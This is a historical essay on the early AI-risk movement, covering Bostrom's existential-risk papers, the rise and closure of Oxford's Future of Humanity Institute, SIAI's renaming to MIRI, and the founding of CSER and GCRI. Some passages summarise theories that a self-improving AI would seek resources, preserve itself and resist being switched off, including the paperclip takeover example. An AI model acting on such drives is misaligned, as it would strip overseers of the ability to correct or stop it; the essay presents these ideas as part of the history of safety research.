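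Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. Three of the four classes depend on that idea. A peaceful and healthy world that never got beyond present human biology would count as an existential disaster, and Bostrom listed "technological arrest" among the crunches. A reader who did not want posthumanity could accept the bangs and reject much of the rest. The one-sentence definition is easier to agree with because it refers only to "potential", without specifying what that is.

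Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that people live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and fourth was a badly programmed superintelligence. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. This was a subjective opinion rather than a calculation, and he added that even 1% would justify serious attention.

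He also proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He put superintelligence among those to speed up. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, he reasoned, and a superintelligence could help with the other dangers. In symbols, let s be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability

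(1 − n) × (1 − s).

If superintelligence comes first and helps to build defences, n falls to a smaller number m, and the probability becomes

(1 − m) × (1 − s).

The second figure is higher for any s below one. But the comparison assumes that s is the same in both cases. If extra years of research would make superintelligence safer, hurrying raises s and may do more harm than good. Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for haste in his 2000 plan, with far less attention to s.

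### How an argument for speed became an argument for safety

Bostrom had moved to Oxford by the time he published *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins as an argument for faster technology. Stars are using up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so every delay in settling space means fewer of those lives. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

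| | Minds running on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star can support | 10⁴² operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| What one person needs | 10¹⁷ operations per second | – |
| People the supercluster can support | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | more than 10¹³ |

Even on the cautious estimate, one second of delay prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

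Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If a settled supercluster would support life at a steady level for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total. Raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point would gain at least 1% of the expected total, and more if success was doubtful to begin with. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

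This removes most of the 2002 paper's reason for haste. An early superintelligence is still worth having if it lowers the total risk. But if waiting makes superintelligence safer, the loss from the delay is almost nothing by comparison.

The argument works only if future lives are worth living and a possible person who never exists counts as a loss. Value must also keep adding up, at least in part, as the population grows, and a life in the distant future must count about as much as a life now. Bostrom said that the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but the rate has to be tiny. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

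People must also be able to tell which actions lower the risk. With stakes this large, a tiny chance of success can outweigh any ordinary good deed, even if the evidence for that chance is weak. Bostrom discussed a version of this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), but he kept the main claim. In *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011), he wrote that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in the risk have enormous expected value.

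In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom considered the view that only people who exist or will exist matter, not those who merely could exist. On this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss comparable in scale to those from poverty and disease. But he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below 1% that a breakthrough, such as a cure for ageing, would let some of these people live to enjoy the settlement of space. If that is possible, speed matters again because people are dying of old age in the meantime. The transhumanist hope of very long lives is therefore a reason for haste, even though concern for people not yet born favours caution.

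The title has since misled readers about which side Bostrom took. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase to mean the loss of the whole future, whereas Bostrom used it to mean what is lost through delay.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin had made his fortune in information technology, written more than a hundred books and begun studying the future. *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes how Martin met Bostrom (Ough, 2025). Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI staff liked to tell of a dinner at which Bostrom sat next to Martin and won him over. Bostrom no longer remembers the order of the dinners and says there was no single turning point.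 Martin died in 2013, so the story rests on second-hand accounts.

In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded FHI, enough to support a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, also credits Martin with speaking up for FHI on visits to Oxford. Martin saw the twenty-first century as "make or break" and expected FHI to watch for long-term problems that the other institutes he funded would miss.

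Bostrom found several of his colleagues in the transhumanist movement, though the institute's funding came from outside it. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, was one of his first recruits and had known him from the Extropians list. Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler joined later.

Sandberg collected the aims that FHI stated on its website over the years.

| Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|
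| October 2005 | To become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" |
| October 2007 | To "pursue big picture questions for humanity" |
| October 2008 | To "bring excellent scholarship to bear" on those questions |
| October 2011 | To "clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future" |
| 2016 | To "shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future" |
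| 2017 | To explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" |

The 2005 version also included a plan to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Later versions left out changing human beings, and from 2016 the aims included making a difference as well as understanding. None of the versions in Sandberg's list mentions AI or extinction, so FHI's projects are better evidence of what it worked on.

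### Human enhancement came first

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics handled the part on cognitive enhancement, the improvement of memory, attention and other mental abilities.

In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published the "reversal test", which applies to people who think that raising human intelligence would be bad. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Without such a reason, they may simply prefer whatever already exists. The test does not prove that enhancement is good, since the harm or effort involved in making a change may be a reason against it.

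In May 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's functional structure into software. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap in 2008. Emulation was close to the transhumanist hope of uploading, and the roadmap listed the scanning methods and computing power it would require.

Money had some influence on this choice of subjects. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg writes that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and that they hoped to use ENHANCE to protect their work on the questions that interested them more. But enhancement was hardly forced on them, because Bostrom had promoted it since the 1990s and changing human beings was part of the first stated aim.

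Work on catastrophic risks continued at the same time, with AI still only one topic among several. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which had chapters on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. FHI held a conference on the same theme that year. Yudkowsky spoke at it, and James Hughes and Martin attended.

### The chapter that became *Superintelligence*

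By 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement research. Sandberg says this was because academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and because the technology seemed likely to have much less effect in the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe.

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing because he found the problem of self-improving machines much deeper than he had expected, and he eventually gave it its own book. Attendees received an early manuscript of that book at the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, FHI's first conference explicitly about AI. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 for technical work on AI safety. It held a second conference in December 2012, alongside a meeting of AGI researchers. Stuart Russell, a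 computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the main lecture at a third in September 2013.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine could combine very high intelligence with almost any final goal, a conclusion Yudkowsky had reached by 2003. He added that most goals would give the machine the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. His best-known example, which he had already used in 2003, is an AI given the task of making paperclips, which improves itself and then turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl to help them build nests and put off the question of how to tame it.

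The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Bostrom spoke to a United Nations committee in October 2015 about the dangers of future technologies. FHI's income rose sharply, and it grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic, including an AI governance team that Allan Dafoe founded in 2017.

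Both the book and the institute's research had critics. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, told Ough that the paperclip machine now seemed out of date, because AI was developing as many systems rather than a single one that takes over. Baum thought it harsh to call this a mistake, since hardly any capable AI existed when Bostrom wrote, and accepted that AI might still develop as Bostrom had described. Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, judged much of FHI's research to be of low quality and objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives produce them. FHI researchers usually replied that a small institute could do little about such broad causes. Ough also suggests that the book may have made company leaders such as Altman more aware of how powerful AGI could be, in which case it spread the ambition to build AGI as well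 as the warning about it.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which belonged to it, from hiring staff and raising money. FHI employed people for two or three years at a time and offered a further contract to only about 30% of them, so the freeze soon reduced its staff. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. FHI's closing statement says that the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and that FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

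The statement blames "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. In his report, Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation" and gives the example of one small grant that took 308 emails to get paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Former staff told Ough that relations worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and that they believed the freeze was meant to stifle their work. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside programmers.

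Other people from FHI put part of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes small offences that annoyed the faculty. Staff travelled without risk assessments, used private email accounts, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the bills. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. FHI had also asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, and staff say that Oxford took this badly. In the final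 report, Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty also valued different things from FHI. It cared about well-cited papers in leading journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was in the same faculty and outlived FHI, so the philosophers more likely objected to FHI's methods and manners than to the subject itself.

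Nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who worked at FHI. The faculty chair declined to comment, and Oxford answered Ough's questions with a general statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He now wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023, when FHI was already shrinking, Sandberg posted on Twitter an apology by Bostrom for a message Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, at the age of 23. In a discussion about offensive ways of putting things, Bostrom had written that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, and used a racial slur to show how most people would understand the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within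 24 hours of sending the message.

Émile P. Torres had found the email. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but later became a critic. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish the email and published it first. He wrote that he completely repudiated it, and called it deeply unfair that unequal schooling, nutrition and health care sometimes lead to differences in mental ability. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, only that this was not his area of expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a former member called it "insensitive".

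Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics underlies longtermism. The email shows what Bostrom believed in 1996, when he was active among the Extropians, but it does not mention existential risk. His 2002 paper is more relevant to the charge, because its list of crunches includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people have more children and humanity slowly becomes less able. Bostrom noted that intelligence scores had in fact been rising and that such a change would take far too long to matter, and he based no policy on the worry.

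Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August 2023 a university representative wrote to him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that his apology was sincere. He returned to work, and the decision not to renew the contracts followed within months.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light. Its effect on the decision to close FHI is harder to judge. The suspension left FHI without a director while its senior staff were trying to save it, and the affair further damaged its reputation. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played any part in the closure and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has not published the faculty's reasons either.

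## How did the Singularity Institute become MIRI?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Eight weeks earlier it had sold its annual conference and its old name to Singularity University, a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley. The sale forced the change. Staff still believed in an intelligence explosion, but they had also come to think that the word "Singularity" put off the AI researchers they wanted to reach.

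### A sponsor of transhumanist conferences

In the spring of 2004 SIAI was still asking donors for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), listed nine donors for March and April. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, reported that SIAI meant to build the world's first AGI and had two confirmed team members. He wrote that SIAI would not begin until it had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. The same bulletin stated that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and that Friendly AI would protect the singularity.

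Emerson also announced that SIAI was sponsoring TransVision 2004, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, in Toronto. The speakers included Bostrom, James Hughes and Natasha Vita-More, the president of the Extropy Institute. In *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey (2004) reported that about 125 people came. SIAI also sponsored the next TransVision, in Caracas in July 2005. In slides from that year, the World Transhumanist Association (2005) listed SIAI under "Transhumanist Communities", next to Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec.

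Some staff came from the same community. Michael Anissimov, who became SIAI's advocacy director in April 2004, belonged to the World Transhumanist Association and had been a founding director of the Immortality Institute, which campaigned against involuntary death (Lifeboat Foundation, *Michael Anissimov*). Michael Vassar, SIAI's president from 2009, had been a transhumanist since reading a children's book on genetics at seven, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

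By 2004, SIAI was also trying to reach a wider public. Its main campaign that year was "3 Laws Unsafe", a website to accompany the film *I, Robot*. SIAI used the site to invite film-goers to ask whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would make an AI moral.

### California and the first Summit

SIAI moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and soon gained wealthier supporters there. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations that winter and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. Three months later, SIAI helped organise the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event at Stanford University.

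Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the Singularity Summit on 13 May 2006, and Yudkowsky sent the press release to the SL4 list (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*). The co-sponsors included SIAI, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association. Drexler, Peterson, More and Bostrom all spoke, so founders of the three main futurist organisations of the 1980s and 1990s appeared on one programme. The organisers also invited people from outside the movement, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, Sebastian Thrun, and the writer Bill McKibben, who took part by video link.

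Bostrom's announced question was whether superintelligence would help reduce other existential risks, such as war with nanotechnology. He and Yudkowsky had once wanted superintelligence developed quickly because they expected it to reduce those risks. Yudkowsky was now asking how to "shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity".

The Summit became a yearly event and ran until 2012. It was held in New York in 2009 and 2011 and in the Bay Area in other years. About 600 people attended in 2007, and by 2011 the Singularity Institute reported that about 1,000 usually attended.

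Journalists treated the Summit as a futurist gathering, often with curiosity and sometimes with sympathy. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, called the participants "technosavants" and ended by hoping that SIAI would create a friendly AI before anyone built another kind. Forbes (2009) advertised its photographs of the New York Summit with the words "The Transhumanists Arrive". It called Kurzweil the Singularity's "main man" and quoted Vassar's warning that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world".

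### Why Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shared a stage

Kurzweil, an inventor, had published the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In his vision, AI does not take over, because people add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they become the superintelligences. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in a May 2006 press article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society that the result could be "very, very good" if people handled it properly and equally bad if they did not.

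At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky explained how he saw the connection. He divided believers in the Singularity into three schools:

- The Event Horizon school, after Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds greater than human exist.
- The Accelerationist school, with Kurzweil as its best-known member, holds that information technology grows exponentially and will bring the Singularity by about the middle of the century.
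- The Intelligence Explosion school, after Good, holds that an intelligence able to improve itself will bootstrap its way to superintelligence.

He told the audience that the three "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". That is partly true, because cheaper computing would make a self-improving AI easier to build. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's curves therefore has a reason to expect Good's intelligence explosion soon. But the curves don't predict what goals such an AI would have, and Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about this.

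The two men were closer on the need for care. SIAI's 2004 bulletin had quoted Kurzweil as saying that people who think about future technology first feel awe, then dread, and then decide to steer a careful course. His announced topics for Stanford included how humans would stay in control. There were practical reasons for the partnership too. SIAI wrote in its 2011 strategic plan that well-known speakers such as Kurzweil made it easier to recruit others, and that the Summit was starting to make a profit.

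The speakers argued with one another. In 2007 Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better products have become. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, expected AI within ten years and probably within five.

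The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk that mattered most for later work on risk. He argued that a self-improving AI would try to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and find creative ways to reach its goals. It could therefore become a dangerous competitor to people without being hostile to them. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* seven years later. Hughes proposed treating self-improving AIs like nuclear weapons and letting only governments own them, whereas Yudkowsky had advised evading regulation in 2000.

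The partnership led to misunderstandings about SIAI. The science writer John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. In a later interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky listed his differences with Kurzweil. He thought that hardware trends cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem, and that the first superhuman minds are unlikely to come from merging people with machines. He also thought it false to tell people that they are on course for "great and wonderful times".

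### Two messages at once

SIAI caused some of the confusion itself. In April 2006 a reader called Kip complained in a comment on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, that SIAI was too sure of a good outcome. Emerson replied that SIAI was not at all confident of one. Kip then quoted SIAI's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and suggested reading "singularity" there as "Friendly AI". But his own bulletin had carried the advice on accelerating the singularity only two years earlier.

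Kip's last question was better. If the Singularity was likely to be a disaster, why not spend the effort on delaying it, "even for a day"? He had already granted one possible answer, that a careful group might need to reach the Singularity before a careless one. That answer works only if the careful group can get there first and knows how to make its AI safe, and SIAI had neither the money nor a finished theory. Emerson thanked Kip for the discussion but did not answer the question.

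### Recruiting through lessons in reasoning

The Summit brought in an audience, but SIAI found most of its later staff and supporters through two blogs about how to think. In April 2003, before either blog existed, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that SIAI needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

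Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 to discuss systematic errors in human judgement. Yudkowsky wrote for it on probability, evidence and self-deception, and later on morality and AI. He began posting about his own past errors over AI only when the blog was nearly two years old. In November and December 2008 he and Hanson debated there whether an AI could suddenly improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind. They had had a similar debate on the Extropians list ten years earlier. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on the same subjects, and that April he finished his long series of posts, known as the Sequences. The network of readers and writers around the two blogs became known as the rationalist community.

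This order suited the subject because the case for AI risk was a chain of abstract arguments about machines that did not exist, and a newcomer who met the conclusion first could easily dismiss it as science fiction. A reader who had spent months on probability and bias was more likely to follow the argument to the end. Yudkowsky also reached people through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel about a Harry who thinks like a scientist, which he began publishing in instalments in February 2010. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across the organisation through it. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer whom SIAI profiled in 2012, also began with the novel, became interested in rationality over several years, and eventually transcribed Summit talks.

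Vassar began building a community of readers in New York in 2006 and 2007, and several of its early members, including the researcher Carl Shulman, joined SIAI's staff. Vassar, Shulman and Anna Salamon then launched a Bay Area programme that brought visiting fellows to SIAI for some weeks of joint research. Many of the fellows had discovered SIAI through LessWrong.

By August 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 cities. In a strategic plan it published online, SIAI called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent" and gave staff the task of recruiting supporters through LessWrong.

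This makes agreement on LessWrong weak evidence that the case for AI risk was sound. People convinced by the arguments had more reason to stay, and the site's founder worked for the organisation that benefited. One critic complained there in 2012 that readers voted down his technical objections without answering them, behaviour he thought more typical of a "support ground for pseudoscientific research" than of an ordinary forum. But the site did not hide disagreement. Other readers could see his complaint, and Hanson, who disputed Yudkowsky's central forecast, had founded the blog where the community began.

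### Muehlhauser's reforms

SIAI's management had not kept up with its audience. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalls spending over a hundred hours with colleagues on the organisation's first strategic plan. He became executive director in November 2011.

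In the plan, SIAI promised to publish tax returns and audited accounts, adopt policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, and give every employee a job description. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reported that in his first year SIAI had built its first full database of donors, started a regular newsletter and begun to track the cost and expected benefit of every major project. He counted more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years combined, though some had been delayed until 2013. His letter mentioned better accounting practices but not the audit.

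He also narrowed SIAI's work in 2012, the year the charity evaluator GiveWell published a severe critique of the institute. The rationality training became a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. In November SIAI tried out the kind of work it wanted to do more of. Yudkowsky and three mathematically trained colleagues spent a week on a single problem in Friendly AI, partly to learn how large such a team should be. They judged the result worth one to three papers.

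In 2011, a reader of the strategic plan asked why SIAI was not also giving up the Summit if it wanted to concentrate on research. Another pointed out in 2012 that the conference brought in much of SIAI's revenue. Selling the Summit let SIAI give it up and be paid for it.

### The sale of the Singularity

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org from SIAI. Kurzweil was the university's chancellor and co-founder, and it taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-growing technologies. SIAI was to find a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers.

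In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser presented the sale as the end of a twelve-year period in which the institute had "largely focused on movement-building". He wrote that the time had come to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Movement-building describes the years after 2006 well, but not the institute's early years. SIAI spent its first three years on a programming language and designs for an AI, and in 2004 it was still hiring people to build one.

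### Was the new name a move away from futurism?

The *Timeline* describes MIRI in 2013 as "distancing itself from broader discussions about the singularity". MIRI (2013) gave a narrower reason in its official announcement, saying it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Researchers it consulted also said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", so it chose a general one, like those of university laboratories.

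Staff had been less guarded in June 2012, six months before the sale, when one of them posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) on LessWrong. The post described a possible supporter who had sent SIAI's summary to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention them. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought that kind of singularity "a bit mental". The staff member asked whether the name was keeping SIAI away from the people it most wanted to reach.

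The post shows that the brand was already a worry, but it does not prove that SIAI would have changed its name without the sale. Singularity University had first approached SIAI about the Summit in late 2011, so talks may already have been under way. The author thought a name change within the next year very unlikely, but it came seven months later. The sale therefore probably decided the date, while the wish to be respected by researchers shaped the choice of name.

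Readers disagreed about how much the name mattered. One knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed SIAI because of it. Another doubted that learning more would have persuaded such a person, since he found some of SIAI's premises more far-fetched than the singularity itself. A third pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who were "at home with weird ideas".

SIAI's idea of its audience had changed quickly. In August 2011 Vassar introduced the strategic plan with a quotation about the influence of the "growing Singularity movement" in Silicon Valley, and the plan still proposed articles for Humanity+ and Kurzweil's website. But it also named the humanist, critical thinking and "optimal philanthropy" communities as new allies. The last of these soon became known as effective altruism. Anissimov left in January 2013, after the sale. When MIRI opened its new website in February,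 it said that the design reflected its turn away from "movement-building" (MIRI, 2013).

The institute's forecasts did not change with its audience. The June post objected only to Kurzweil's meaning of "singularity" and said that SIAI had always meant the intelligence explosion. Two days after the renaming, MIRI published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. The official announcement said that the mission remained the same, and the charitable purposes that MIRI adopted in 2013 still allowed it, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

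## Why did established scientists found new organisations after 2011?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought universities neglected the risk of human extinction partly because the subject sounded like science fiction. He and other academics founded new organisations to give the subject the respectability that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) lacked. Five opened in the United States and Britain between 2011 and 2016. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, co-founded two of them after learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky's blog posts.

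### What AI researchers thought in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz told *The New York Times* that year that some technologists' visions reminded him of the Rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will rise to heaven.

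Horvitz and Selman summed up the discussions in an interim report in August 2009. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a singularity was coming, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They suggested explaining to the public why scientists were not worried. But they wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so researchers could study how likely one was.

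The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but it is short and does not examine Good's argument in detail. People who took AI risk seriously in 2009 had little support from the profession, and four of the next five organisations began outside computer science.

### Two risk analysts

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. They had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for people who study all kinds of risk. GCRI's stated mission is to develop "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats". Neither founder was famous, and GCRI mentions no futurist group in its account of its origin.

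GCRI studied nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and volcanic eruptions as well as AI. Baum (2015) wrote on an effective altruist forum that GCRI concentrated on catastrophes that could do "major permanent harm", which is close to Bostrom's idea of existential risk. Whether harm is permanent depends on whether the survivors can recover, so GCRI also studied how survivors would eat, keep warm and rebuild. The Future of Life Institute's *OK, we survived the cataclysm. Now what?* describes this as one of GCRI's main subjects.

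The field was small. Open Philanthropy, a funder that surveyed it, found that FHI and MIRI had the largest budgets, at about $1.1 million a year each.

### Tallinn's route from a blog to a taxi

Tallinn told the interviewer Nathan Labenz in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) that he first read about self-improving AI in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He searched the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute" for bugs, as he would a computer program, and found none. Skype had given him a good reputation in the software business, and he decided to use it to support arguments that people would otherwise ignore. He also spoke at a Singularity Summit.

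In May 2011 Tallinn defended SIAI to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" (at least 10%) and compared SIAI's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky replied that nobody yet knew how the bomb worked, so ideas from 2011 might be useless to the experts who eventually had to deal with it. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suspected that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what actually happened.

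Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so the burden of proof lay with people who said that SIAI's work could not help. That argument is a reason to look for solutions, but it does not show that SIAI was likely to find them. Tallinn thought that SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He knew of at most five research groups that cared about safety, and he said the world needed many more.

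That summer Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Price, who was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was at least as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) that he already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who found it so urgent, let alone someone with a practical career in software. Tallinn's success with Skype was enough to make Price reconsider the argument, although it was little evidence of when AGI will arrive or what it will do.

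Tallinn argued in a lecture in Cambridge in February 2012 that policymakers should take existential risks from AGI seriously. The university's Centre for Science and Policy recorded the event in *The intelligence stairway* (2012).

### Cambridge makes the subject respectable

Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had warned about man-made catastrophes in *Our Final Century* (2003) and was most concerned about biotechnology. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his description of the futurists Vinge and Kurzweil as "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Like Horvitz, Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

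In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three men were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It would study "extinction-level" risks from technology, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Price described the aim as "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones". He admitted that some of the ideas seemed far-fetched, and gave this as a reason for the centre. He argued that if any of the risks were real, scholars added to the danger by avoiding them for "sociological reasons", and that Cambridge could offer "prominence and academic respectability".

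Price set out his own case for worrying about AI in the 2013 essay:

1. Human intelligence is a product of biological accidents and limits. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and run on very little energy.
2. This intelligence has hardly changed for thousands of years, and it is what gives people control over their surroundings.
3. Technology does not share the brain's limits, and may soon do what brains do much faster and better.
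4. The most important fixed point in human life would then move, and nobody has good grounds for confidence that people would come through safely.

The third step is the most disputed, and Price defended it with two arguments. The first is that brains are made of ordinary matter, so if people understood how they work, they could in principle build something similar. The second is that anyone who thinks AI will stop at some level, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, has to explain what biology did next that no machine could do.

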